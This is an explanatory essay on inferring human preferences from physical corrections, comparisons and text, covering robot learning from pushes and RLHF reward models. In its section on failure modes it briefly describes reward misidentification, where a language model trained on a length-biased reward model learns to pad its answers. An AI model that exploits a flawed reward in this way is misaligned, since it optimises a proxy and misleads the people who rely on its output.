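# Does physical interaction reveal human preferences better than text alone?

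## What it means to infer preferences from actions, results or text

Reward inference is the problem of working out what a person wants from what they do, choose or say. Designers of both robots and language models face it because people can rarely write down in advance everything they want from a machine. For example, a robot arm might carry a mug of coffee from a cabinet down to a table, holding it higher above the table than a person sitting nearby would like. That person can push the arm down, tell it to go lower, or watch recordings of two motions and pick the one they prefer.

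Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, use the mug example to argue that a robot should treat a deliberate push as evidence about what the person wants. People often push a robot on purpose because it is doing the task wrongly or not to their taste. But most controllers for robots that work near people treat an outside force as a disturbance. The arm gives way safely, then returns to its planned path once the person lets go, so the person has to push again.

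To use that evidence, a robot needs some representation of what the person wants. The standard one is a reward function, a rule that scores the robot's trajectory (the full path of states and actions it follows during the task) by how well it matches the person's preferences. The rule uses features, which are measurable aspects of behaviour such as the mug's height above the table or its tilt. Each feature has a weight, a number for how much the person cares about it, and the score is the sum of every feature multiplied by its weight. (Losey and colleagues also subtract a penalty for the person's own effort, since the robot should not count on being helped.) The robot can measure the features but has to infer the weights, which differ between people and can change from one day to the next.

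Suppose height and tilt both run from 0 to 1, and the person's weights are −2 for height and −5 for tilt, negative because the person wants less of both. A high, level path with height 0.8 and tilt 0 scores −1.6. A low path with height 0.3 and a slight tilt of 0.1 scores −1.1, so the person prefers it. Someone more worried about spills, with a weight of −10 for tilt, would score both paths −1.6.

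Reward inference estimates the weights from the person's reaction, and a single reaction rarely settles them. A person who picks the low path may strongly dislike height, or may not mind a tilted mug. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a starker example, in which a person compares two routes for a robot, one of them across a rug. Both routes end at the goal, so the choice carries no information about how much the person cares whether the robot gets there.

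The robot infers weights instead of just copying the corrected path because the weights also apply in new situations. As Losey and colleagues point out, a robot that has learned to stay close to one table will also stay close to a second table it reaches later.

### How comparisons of text train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known use of reward inference, involves no robot. It trains a model towards outputs that people, or a model of their judgements, rate higher. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the process into three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer questions and follow instructions. Next, people read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use many of these pairwise comparisons to train a reward model, typically a language model with a small extra layer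 that outputs a single number for each answer. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}}$$

Here $i$ and $j$ are the two answers, $r_i$ and $r_j$ are their scores, and $P(i \succ j)$ is the probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$. The constant $e$, about 2.718, is the base of natural logarithms. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If $i$ scores one point higher than $j$, the probability is about 73%, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

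Each probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. A reward model therefore has no fixed zero, and a high score means that an answer beats others like it, even if all of them are poor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, accordingly treats a reward model as a proxy fitted to comparisons, not an absolute measure.

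The formula is not specific to text. In one of the founding experiments of RLHF, in 2017, people compared clips of software agents playing Atari games, and *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) uses the same equation with stretches of behaviour in place of answers. It also applies to the two mug recordings. With scores of −1.1 and −1.6, the person should pick the low path about 62% of the time. (The formula is the two-option case of the Boltzmann-rational model, which assumes that the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its reward.) Statistically, a choice between two recorded motions is therefore the same kind of evidence as a choice between two paragraphs, but the two differ in what the person has seen and what the learner can observe.

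In text-only preference learning, people judge or comment on written outputs, and the learner observes no results in the world. After a language model's initial training on text, developers now combine human comparisons with worked examples of good answers and rewards for tasks that software can check, such as mathematics problems. Other AI systems now supply some of the preference labels. Lambert thinks the preference stage mostly shapes style, along with other subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

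### Why manner matters when a machine approaches a person

Style has a counterpart in robotics, where it can hurt someone. *Physically Assistive Robots* (Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak, 2023) defines these robots as ones that help people through physical interaction, for example by feeding them, dressing them, fetching objects or helping them move about. One commercial example is Obi, a table-top arm that scoops food from a bowl and carries it to the user's mouth. *Kiri-Spoon* (2025) uses Obi as its test platform.

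The user and designer of a machine like this can agree on the task but disagree about how to do it. A mistake in feeding can cause choking or cuts. Nanavati and colleagues found that users often want to choose the next bite themselves, and that some also want to decide when it comes. They also describe a drinking aid that lets the user control how far the glass tilts. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, give the example of a person with a spinal cord injury who may need the robot to keep well away from the wheelchair and to approach slowly enough that the person feels secure.

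These preferences interact, so they are hard to write as a list of separate weights. Shankar and colleagues note that someone might prefer a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, but still strongly dislike a robot that is both fast and silent because it startles them. People can also have different reasons for the same preference. One user wants a slower arm because of a physical limitation, another because slowness feels safe, and either might naturally say "it's too fast". Researchers can't avoid these problems by using whatever is easiest to measure. Nanavati and colleagues warn that studies often assume users want the robot to optimise the researchers' chosen metric, which earlier work has sometimes shown to be false.

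Many of the people who most need an assistive robot cannot easily push one. All ten participants in the study by Shankar and colleagues had partial or complete paralysis, with limited use of their arms. A physical correction is any push, pull or control input that changes what the robot is doing, and these users would often have to give corrections through a joystick or another device. Contact with the robot's arm and input through a device are different signals, so evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

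### Channel, timing and context

"Physical interaction versus text" sounds like a single contrast. It bundles together three.

The channel is the form of the signal, such as a push, a sentence or a click on one of two options. To vary only the channel, an experimenter could stop a robot arm halfway through a motion, when it is holding a mug too high. One person then pushes the arm down, and another says "lower". Both have watched the same half of the motion, and the robot has the same sensors in each case. Either signal still needs a grounding, a mapping from the signal to the robot behaviour it refers to, because "lower" doesn't specify a distance and the push moves one point of the path without specifying what should happen to the rest.

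Timing concerns what the person has seen before judging. A person might say the same words, "go lower", when shown a planned path on a screen or after the mug has landed and the coffee has spilled over the rim. The first is foresight feedback, given before the person learns how things turned out, and the second is hindsight feedback. Timing can vary in the same way without a robot. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) study chatbots that give shopping advice, where a customer can rate the conversation immediately or after finding out whether the purchase met their needs.

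Context is the information the learner has about the situation. Suppose two people push two robots down in the same way at the same moment. One robot records only its joint angles and the force, while the other also has a camera that shows a lamp hanging over the table. The first robot can infer only that the person wants it lower. The second can also consider that the person was protecting the lamp, in which case height would not matter at a table with no lamp above it.

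*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) supports this kind of separation. The researchers sort feedback along nine dimensions, with a household robot and a text generator as running examples, and treat how a person expresses feedback separately from whether it concerns observed or imagined behaviour. They also criticise current RLHF for often leaving out context, meaning the person's background, the task and the immediate exchange. Their "observed" category can still include feedback given before the person knows the consequences, since someone who has read a chatbot's answer has already observed it.

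Existing systems already mix actions, results and text, which a simple contrast between physical interaction and text obscures. In the study by Shankar and colleagues, participants watched a moving robot on video and gave feedback on it in words. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira, 2026) describes VoicePilot, which 11 older adults used to direct an Obi by speech. Although the setting was physical, ambiguous commands still led to behaviour the users had not intended.

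A fair test would change one factor at a time and check the inferred weights, or the resulting behaviour, against what the person wanted. This is hard because physical and text feedback usually differ in several ways at once. A person who pushes a robot arm is normally within reach of it and watching the result, while the robot records its own position and the force, whereas people who rate a chatbot's answer have often seen no result, and the learner receives little besides the text and the rating. If the robot infers its user's preferences more accurately, the cause could be the push, the visible result or the sensor data.

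### What can go wrong

Six problems can come between what a person wants and what the machine ends up doing.

- Ambiguous evidence: one signal fits several reward functions, and the learner has no grounds for choosing among them.
- Unintended learning: a weight changes that the person did not mean to correct, as when a push that lowers the mug also tilts it.
- Misspecification: what the person cares about, such as the lamp, is missing from the set of reward functions the learner considers.
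- Reward misidentification: a learned reward predicts held-out preferences (those kept back from training) well but produces bad behaviour when a system optimises it.
- Judgements swayed by the system's own output: an answer raises the person's expectations, and the person rates the expectations.
- Burden on the person: giving the feedback costs time, effort and attention.

Reward misidentification is easy to miss because a reward model can pass the usual check against new comparisons even when it has learned the wrong reward. Suppose that longer answers were mostly the better ones in a set of comparisons. A reward model could then score length itself and agree with most new comparisons of the same sort, but a language model trained on it could learn to pad its answers. Lambert lists length bias among the known difficulties of RLHF. The general reason, according to *From Approximation to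 Emergence*, is that comparisons don't fully determine the reward outside the range of the data, and optimisation can carry a system out of that range.

Giving feedback burdens people even before it leads to errors, and that burden limits how much evidence a learner receives. In the study by Shankar and colleagues, covering every pair of robot settings required 153 comparisons, but participants completed only about 41 within the 30-minute limit the researchers set to prevent extreme fatigue. Giving no feedback can also burden people. In one of the studies behind *Control Without Control* (2026), people without impairments used an assistive robot that did not adapt to them, and they reported making up for its fixed actions themselves.

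## What theory says a push, a comparison and a sentence reveal

Jeon and colleagues treat a push, a comparison and a sentence each as a choice, which lets them weigh these different signals on one scale. For any signal, their framework, reward-rational choice, needs the set of options the person chose from and a grounding that maps each option to one or more robot trajectories. The grounding is necessary because a reward function scores only trajectories. To interpret the sentence "Do not go over the water", the learner scores the trajectories that the sentence stands for.

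The Boltzmann-rational model then gives the probability that a person with reward function $r$ picks option $c^*$ from the set $C$:

$$P(c^* \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c^*))}}{\sum_{c \in C} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}$$

Here $\psi$ is the grounding. If an option maps to several trajectories, $r(\psi(c))$ is their average reward. The number $\beta$ is the person's rationality. At $\beta = 0$ the person picks at random, and at higher values they pick the best option more reliably. With two options and $\beta = 1$, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again.

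The three signals differ only in what goes into the formula.

| Signal | Options | Grounding | Top line of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | Each trajectory stands for itself | $e^{\beta r(\xi_1)}$ |
| Correction | Every displacement $\Delta q$ the person could have given the robot at that moment | The robot's path $\xi_R$, bent smoothly through the displaced point, with both ends fixed | $e^{\beta r(\xi_R + A^{-1}\Delta q)}$ |
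| Sentence | Every instruction $\lambda$ the learner can interpret | All trajectories that fit the instruction, each equally likely | $e^{\beta\, \bar r(\lambda)}$ |

The matrix $A^{-1}$ spreads the displacement along the path so that neighbouring points move too. The term $\bar r(\lambda)$ is the average reward of the trajectories that fit the sentence. Each denominator sums the numerator's expression over all the options.

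The robot uses the formula to infer the reward function from a choice. It starts with a probability for each candidate reward function, multiplies each one by the probability of the observed choice under that reward function, and rescales the results to add up to one.

Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential (Boltzmann) form by imagining a person who settles for "good enough" and on average falls short of the best option by a fixed amount. Of all the patterns of choice with that average, the Boltzmann pattern requires the fewest further assumptions. That makes it a sensible default, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way. Using the formula also requires assuming that people know what each option will lead to, which is doubtful when they judge before seeing the result.

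The set of options matters even for language. A robot that never moves would satisfy the instruction "Do not go into the water." But someone who wanted the robot to stay still would probably have said so, and a learner that considers the other available sentences can infer this.

### Which rewards each signal rules out

In Jeon and colleagues' rug example, the reward has separate weights for going on the rug, getting it dirty and reaching the goal. For simplicity, they assume the person never errs, so each signal rules out every set of weights under which another option would have been better.

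When the person prefers a route around the rug to a route across it, the comparison rules out all the rewards under which going on the rug is good, which is half of the possible weights. A full demonstration rules out more, because the person could have shown the robot any route. Some of those routes graze the rug and some never reach the goal, so the demonstration also rules out rewards under which dirt is good or the goal is bad.

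A correction rules out nearly as many possible rewards as a demonstration does. Like the comparison, though, it gives no information about the goal, because every corrected path ends there. In this example, the instruction "Avoid the rug" narrows the possible rewards about as far as the correction does. In theory, then, a push has no built-in advantage over a sentence.

This grounding fixes the end of the path, so a correction cannot reveal that the destination is wrong. If someone pushes a robot arm because it is taking the mug to the wrong table, the learner can only interpret the push as an objection to the route. A designer could choose a grounding that lets the destination change, but the learner would then have to decide whether each push was an objection to the route or to the destination.

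### One push and one sentence

In the mug example, suppose the features are nearness to the table and uprightness, and a person's push brings the mug closer to the table but tilts it, changing the features by (+1, −0.5). The robot considers three equally likely hypotheses about the weights and treats the push as a choice between pushing and doing nothing, with $\beta = 1$.

| Hypothesis | Weights | Change in reward | Probability of pushing | After the push | After the sentence |
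|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the mug near the table | (2, 0) | +2 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Wants the mug upright | (0, 2) | −1 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Likes tilted cups | (0, −2) | +1 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.09 |

Under the first hypothesis, the push raises the reward by 2, so the probability of pushing is $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or 0.88. The probabilities of pushing under the three hypotheses add up to 1.88, so the first hypothesis has a probability of 0.88/1.88, or 0.47, after the push. "Likes tilted cups" still has a probability of 0.39 because the push changed both features, and the robot can't determine which change the person wanted.

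Repeating the same push helps little. The probabilities become 0.56, 0.05 and 0.39, and the probability of the odd hypothesis doesn't change. If the second push instead lowers the mug while straightening it, a change of (+1, +0.5), the probabilities become 0.66, 0.17 and 0.17.

Suppose that after the first push the person also says "closer to the table", and that the probability of this sentence is 0.8 under the first hypothesis and 0.1 under each of the others. Multiplying and rescaling gives 0.88, 0.03 and 0.09. The sentence changes the probabilities more than the push did, but only because of the likelihoods assumed for it. "Not like that" might be equally likely under all three hypotheses, in which case it would leave the probabilities unchanged. The calculation also assumes that one of the three hypotheses is right.

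Multiplying the two likelihoods also requires the push and the sentence to be independent given the person's reward. Jeon and colleagues point out that this breaks down when people can choose which kind of feedback to give, since the choice is itself informative. In a simulation where the person could either correct the robot or switch it off, a learner that took this choice into account ruled out more possible rewards than one that did not. But when the simulated person picked the type of feedback at random, treating the choice as informative led to large errors. For example, if someone can't push a robot arm, a robot that treats their speaking as a decision not to push will learn something false.

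### What else the person could have done

So far, the only alternative to the push has been doing nothing. Suppose there is also a third option, a clean push that lowers the mug without tilting it (+1, 0), and everything else stays the same. After the original, tilting push, the probabilities are then 0.39 for nearness, 0.13 for uprightness and 0.48 for "likes tilted cups", which becomes the leading hypothesis.

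If the person could have pushed the arm without tilting the mug, it is reasonable to infer that they wanted it tilted. If the arm's joints made that impossible, the same push would lead the robot to infer a preference the person may not have.

Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner can get such implicit sets of options wrong. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) examines the consequences. In one example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping is all they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet learns that they like flashy wrapping, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

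They then ran simulations in four small grid worlds containing lava. The simulated people gave demonstrations rather than pushes, and the learner sometimes had the wrong list of the demonstrations they could have given. Regret measured the reward lost compared with a learner that had the right list. Median regret was zero for every kind of mistake, so a wrong list often did no harm. But for the worst kind, regret averaged about 2.1 and reached 24.7, while for the two most similar kinds it never exceeded 1.7.

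The worst kind arises when the person can't give the best demonstration and has options that the learner has left out. The person picks the best route available, which may still be long and cross a lot of lava. If every other route the learner considers is better, the person appears to have chosen the worst one on purpose. The learner then infers that the person prefers long routes through lava, which is the opposite of the truth.

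Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards too long a list, which makes this worst case less likely. I think that is a sensible precaution, but extra options can also mislead. In the mug example, the inferred taste for tilted cups came from an extra option the person may not have had. On average in their results, an overlong list slightly helped when the best option was open to the person (regret of −0.04) and hurt when it was not (0.23).

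Comparisons have an advantage here because the designer knows which two paragraphs or recordings the person saw. The possible pushes are harder to know because they depend on the person's reach and strength, the joints of the arm and the device in between. The advantage is only partial, since the shopper had both packets on the shelf.

### Rewards that unlimited data cannot separate

Even a learner with the right options and unlimited data may not be able to find the person's reward function. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied how to recover a reward from behaviour that is already optimal, and found that a large set of rewards usually fits. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes, a reward that is zero everywhere always fits, because it makes every behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell suggested picking a reward that makes the observed behaviour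 stand out as clearly as possible from the alternatives, but the data can't confirm that choice.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which rewards remain indistinguishable for several kinds of data. For example, the robot might gain five extra points whenever the mug enters the space above the table and lose five whenever it leaves. If later rewards aren't discounted, every path that enters and leaves that space has the same total as it would without these changes. The best behaviour therefore stays the same, and watching it reveals nothing about the added and subtracted points.

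Their less intuitive result on comparisons is that people who make mistakes in the Boltzmann pattern reveal more than people who never make any. How often they pick the low path shows how much better it is, whereas someone who never errs picks it every time, whether the gap is a hundredth of a point or a hundred points. For the same reason, many repetitions of the tilting push would slowly favour nearness over a taste for tilt, because the probability of pushing is 0.88 under the first and 0.73 under the second. A person who never erred would push in either case, so no number of repetitions would tell the two apart.

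The extra information depends on the mistakes having exactly the assumed pattern, and on seeing the same choice often enough to measure how frequent the mistakes are. Skalse and colleagues stress both conditions. A robot that receives three or four pushes from one user can't measure how often that user makes mistakes.

Much of the remaining ambiguity is harmless if the robot stays in the same environment and only has to find the best behaviour there. The trouble starts when it moves. Skalse and colleagues prove that if actions have different effects in the new environment, a reward that fitted the old one perfectly can be essentially unconstrained wherever the effects differ. (The proof assumes that the reward can depend on the state an action leads to.)

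In their framework, combining two sources of data always reduces ambiguity if each can resolve something the other can't. But most of the sources they studied leave similar ambiguities when the environment is fixed, and they see more promise in data from several environments. They didn't analyse pushes specifically, but a push that the learner interprets as "better than no push" is a comparison, so it leaves at least the ambiguity of a comparison. By this reasoning, watching how someone corrects the robot in a second kitchen could help more than adding speech in the first.

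Text also leaves the reward ambiguous. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the reward behind language models that had been trained to be less toxic. Each pair of outputs rules out some reward weights, but many sets of weights fit all the pairs. Adding constraints from the pairs that the reconstructed reward got wrong, or scored almost equally, provably shrinks the set of candidates but doesn't reduce it to one.

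### Preferences or mistakes

All of this assumes a particular model of human error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a learner could infer without such a model. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner that turns the reward into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's biases and mistakes. The learner sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

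Behaviour alone can't reveal a person's reward function, because some planner connects any behaviour to any reward function. A person who keeps pushing the mug down may want it low and be good at getting what they want, or may want it high and be perfectly bad at getting it. In the mug example, setting $\beta$ to −1 describes someone who tends to choose the worse option. The same push then gives probabilities of 0.11, 0.65 and 0.24, which makes "wants the mug upright" the most probable explanation.

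Armstrong and Mindermann show that the second story is simpler than it sounds. The standard formal measure of simplicity is the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward, and reversing both adds only a few symbols. The simplest explanations are useless, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. A realistic account of someone's biases is much longer, so a preference for simplicity counts against it. Observing the person in more environments doesn't necessarily help either.

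Everyday reward inference works because people make assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. People share many of these, so they often agree about what a stranger wants. The Boltzmann model is also a normative assumption, and a fairly strong one, because it treats mistakes as random. If a stiff arm makes every user tilt the mug the same way, the model will count that systematic mistake as a preference.

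Switching from pushes to speech doesn't avoid this problem. Saying "I want it lower" is also behaviour, and the learner still has to assume that people tend to say what they want. Asking people which of their own actions were mistakes is of limited help, because their answers vary with how the question is worded. In practice I would worry more about the stiff arm than about the perfectly perverse person, because a designer could easily overlook the arm's stiffness but wouldn't build a robot on the assumption that people are perverse.

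### Whether the force of a push supplies what rankings lack

Two papers from 2025 argue that text-based training is limited more specifically by its use of ordinal comparisons, which record which option is better but not by how much. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) show in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that this missing information can ruin the result even when the comparisons are unlimited, error-free and collected during training on any outputs the developers choose.

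In one of their examples, a model has three strategies for answering questions. It can't tell three questions apart, so it has to use the same strategy for all of them. The numbers below are chosen to fit the example's conditions.

| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

C is the best strategy overall, but it doesn't rank first on any question. Standard RLHF behaves like an election in which each question gives two points to the top-ranked strategy and one to the runner-up. A gets four points, C three and B two, so A wins. If each of C's 0.9 scores were 0.1 instead, every ranking would stay the same, but C's total would fall to 0.3 and A would be the best. A method that receives only the rankings can't identify the best strategy in both cases.

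The general theorem covers any starting model and any training method that uses only rankings, provided there are far more possible questions than strategies. For each combination of model and method, there is some goal on which the trained model falls short of the best achievable model by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't establish how often ordinary goals lead to a shortfall this large.

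Zhao and colleagues offer a plausible everyday case, the habit of going back to check one's work, which is tedious on easy questions but valuable on hard ones. For each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they paired two correct answers, one that backtracked and one that did not. The judge preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases, but it was a language model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for human raters, so the result only suggests what people would prefer.

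Skalse and colleagues found that the noise in people's choices reveals how much they care if the noise has the exponential form. Zhao and colleagues show that with another plausible form, in which the odds follow the ratio of the two scores, the guarantee fails again. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove a similar impossibility result in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* and add an objection. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and nearly everyone prefers correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the choice frequencies are almost identical even though the stakes are very different. Real datasets also usually contain only one judgement of each pair, so there is no frequency to measure.

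A push has a size as well as a direction, but I doubt that its size directly supplies the missing information about how strongly a person holds a preference. In Jeon and colleagues' grounding, the size of a correction determines which path the person is asking for. Someone who mildly prefers the mug ten centimetres lower and someone who cares about it a great deal should both move it ten centimetres.

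People also find it hard to get the size of a correction right. Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* that the range of helpful sizes shrinks as the robot approaches the motion the person wants, so people easily overshoot. Their method uses only the direction of the correction. The person changes the robot's control input in any direction that improves the motion, and the robot discards the weights that don't fit that direction. The method provably converges on the right weights if the corrections point the right way on average and the person's goal is a weighted sum of features the robot already has.

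Direction alone is enough for Jin and colleagues, but rankings alone fail for Zhao and colleagues, because the two papers make different assumptions about the reward. Jin's robot has a short list of features whose weights are the same everywhere, so a trade-off learned in one place applies everywhere else. Zhao's questions can each have any scores, so learning about the first doesn't reveal how much the third matters. A robot would have the same problem if its user's preferences in each room were unrelated, however many times the user pushed it.

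Text can also show how strongly people prefer something, if they are asked. Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 judgements of how much people would hypothetically pay to replace one answer with a better one. The raters said this took roughly 6–10% longer than simply choosing. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. Zhao and colleagues add that, in theory, a small amount of such data can keep the loss within a constant factor, since the number of scores needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies.

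The effort a person puts into a physical correction can indicate how much they value it. If someone minds the effort of a push as much as losing half a point, and they push anyway, then the improvement is probably worth at least half a point to them. But Whitfill and Slocum had to rescale each rater's amounts before comparing them, and a robot would have to do the same with effort, because a light push from someone with a weak grip may take more effort than a hard shove from someone else.

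## Laboratory experiments with robots that learn from being pushed

A robot that learns from a push has to learn while it is still moving. Otherwise, the person has to keep pushing until the task is over. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) presented a method fast enough to learn during the movement and reported tests of it on a real robot arm. Losey and colleagues published the full account in 2021. Much of the later work on physical corrections builds on this method or uses it for comparison.

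### How a push changes the weights

The method divides the state of the world into a part the robot can measure, the positions and velocities of its joints, and a part it can't, the person's weights. The standard name for a decision problem with a hidden part is a partially observable Markov decision process. Each push is an observation of the hidden weights. (Ordinary controllers fit the same description. They amount to assuming that every push is equally likely whatever the person wants, in which case a push carries no information.)

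The reward at each moment is

$$r = \theta \cdot \phi - \lambda \lVert u_H \rVert^2$$

Here $\phi$ lists the features, $\theta$ lists their weights, $u_H$ is the force the person applies, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on the person's effort.

Computing the robot's best response to every push takes far too long for an arm that has to react within about a second, so Bajcsy and colleagues simplify the problem. Their robot plans as if it were about to learn the true weights, so it never moves just to see how the person reacts and never relies on being pushed. It keeps only its best estimate of the weights instead of a probability for every possible set. It also scores whole trajectories, which is much quicker than working out the long-run value of every possible action.

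When the person pushes, the robot first works out what path the push might have been asking for. It bends its planned path $\xi_R$ into a new path $\xi_H$:

$$\xi_H = \xi_R + \mu A^{-1} U_H$$

$U_H$ is the person's force at the moment of the push and zero at every other moment. The matrix $A^{-1}$ spreads the change along the path, as in Jeon and colleagues' grounding, and $\mu$ sets how far a given force bends the path.

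Next, the robot asks how probable this new path would be under different weights. It assumes that people tend to ask for paths with a higher reward that don't differ too much from the current one:

$$P(\xi_H \mid \xi_R, \theta) \approx e^{\theta \cdot (\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)) - \lambda \lVert \xi_H - \xi_R \rVert^2}$$

$\Phi$ is the total of each feature along a path. The full Boltzmann formula would divide by a sum over every path the person could have asked for. Bajcsy and colleagues approximate that sum from the robot's original path alone, which turns the push into a comparison between two paths. The robot therefore doesn't have to list the other possible pushes, but it learns the same thing from a push that tilts the mug whether or not the person could have avoided tilting it.

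The robot also starts with an initial estimate $\hat\theta^0$ and treats weights far from it as less likely. After several pushes, its best estimate is the $\theta$ that maximises

$$\sum_{\tau=0}^{t} \theta \cdot \big(\Phi(\xi_H^\tau) - \Phi(\xi_R^\tau)\big) - \frac{1}{2\alpha}\lVert \theta - \hat\theta^0 \rVert^2$$

The first part favours weights that make the corrected paths score well above the originals, and the second keeps the estimate from moving too far. The effort penalty has dropped out because it doesn't depend on $\theta$. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update rule:

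$$\hat\theta^{t+1} = \hat\theta^{t} + \alpha\big(\Phi(\xi_H^t) - \Phi(\xi_R^t)\big)$$

The robot takes the change in each feature between the original path and the corrected one, multiplies it by a learning rate $\alpha$, and adds the result to that feature's weight. It then plans a new path with the new weights. Earlier methods used nearly the same rule to learn from corrections between attempts at a task, while Bajcsy and colleagues applied it during the task.

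In the mug example, the push brought the mug closer to the table but also tilted it, changing nearness by +1 and uprightness by −0.5. If both weights start at zero and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the new weights are 0.1 for nearness and −0.05 for uprightness. The robot has correctly learned to keep the mug near the table, but it has also learned to tilt it. Under these weights, a path that lowers and tilts the mug as the push did gains 0.125 points, while one that lowers it by the same amount but keeps it level gains only 0.1.

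Making the same push again doubles both weights, so the taste for tilt grows as fast as the taste for nearness. To remove it, the person has to straighten the mug in a separate push. The earlier calculation with three hypotheses left the robot unsure whether the person wanted nearness or tilt. A robot that keeps a single estimate has no record of that doubt. (A variant that changes only one weight at a time would ignore the tilt here and arrive at (0.1, 0).)

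Under this rule, a harder push also bends the path further, which usually changes the features more and so changes the weights more. Someone with a weak grip might therefore have to push longer or more often to teach the same preference, unless a designer raised $\mu$ for that person.

After each update, the robot follows its new path with impedance control, which makes the arm behave like a spring attached to the planned path. Losey and colleagues have the robot replan the whole path from the start of the task, although it needs only the part still ahead. If the plan always began at the arm's current position, the arm would never resist a push, and the person couldn't feel where it was headed. Contact can therefore give the person information about the robot's plan while giving the robot information about the person, which a typed comment can't do on its own.

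### Learning compared with yielding

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people from the University of California, Berkeley, and a JACO2, a robot arm with seven joints. The arm carried a cup in three tasks and began each one with the wrong weights. In one task it let the cup tilt, in another it carried the cup too high above the table, and in the third it passed over a laptop. Participants had to correct the motion with as little pushing as possible. They did each task twice with the learning robot and twice with a robot under plain impedance control, which yielded to a push and then resumed its original plan.

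Participants used less force with the learning robot than with the impedance robot, and they spent less of the 15-second motion pushing. The cup's path also came closer to the desired one, which Bajcsy and colleagues measured as task cost, the gap between the relevant feature and its value on the ideal path. The F statistics, which compare the difference between the two robots with the unexplained variation, were 86.3 for force, 75.5 for time and 21.9 for task cost, all with p < 0.0001. Participants improved slightly on their second attempt with the impedance robot but not with the learning one, which may mean the impedance robot is easier to get used to.

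Participants also rated both robots on a seven-point survey, in which higher scores are better.

| What participants rated | Impedance | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| The robot understood what they wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| The robot needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| The robot worked with them | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Its response was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |
| Its response was not surprising | 3.10 | 3.70 |

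The first three differences are large and statistically significant, but the design made some of the gap inevitable. The first score was based partly on the statement "The robot learned from my corrections", which was false of the impedance robot.

The last two differences are not significant (p = 0.82 and 0.37), so the experiment did not detect the gain in predictability that Bajcsy and colleagues had expected from learning. Participants' comments suggest that they could see the robot improve without understanding what it was doing. One said that after a hard enough push it seemed "to fall into another mode". This is a limitation for someone who has to supervise a robot, because good behaviour on the current task doesn't show them which weight has changed or what the robot will do on the next task.

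Losey and colleagues used simulations to check how much their shortcuts reduced performance. They compared the real-time method with a slower offline solution that keeps a full set of probabilities for the weights. The simulated robot was a point moving in a plane, and the simulated person wanted it to carry a cup closer to the table. When the person pushed in the way the method assumes, the normalised regret, a measure of the reward lost compared with ideal behaviour, was 0.55 for the offline solution and 0.62 for the real-time method. Both did far better than impedance control.

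That is a small loss, but the test was easy. It had only one unknown weight, and the offline solution considered only two values for it. The researchers also set the learning rate so that the two methods would agree after the first push. The offline solution isn't exact either, because it also plans as if the true weights were about to become known.

A second simulation compared a robot that learned from pushes with one that kept the bent path but inferred nothing from it. The simulated person wanted the cup kept away from a laptop. After four corrections, the learning robot followed the desired path by itself. The other robot needed more corrections and more effort from the person, because each push changed the path only locally and left the rest of the plan wrong. This baseline is harder to beat than impedance control because the robot keeps the change made by each push. However, Losey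 and colleagues ran this comparison only in simulation.

### What the first study could not test

In the user study, a robot that learned from pushes did better than one that couldn't learn. That was the only comparison, so the study doesn't show whether pushing is a better way to teach a robot than other methods. No participant gave instructions in words. Each task left only one weight to learn, and the designers had already given the robot the relevant feature, so a robot that could interpret the word "lower" might have done equally well.

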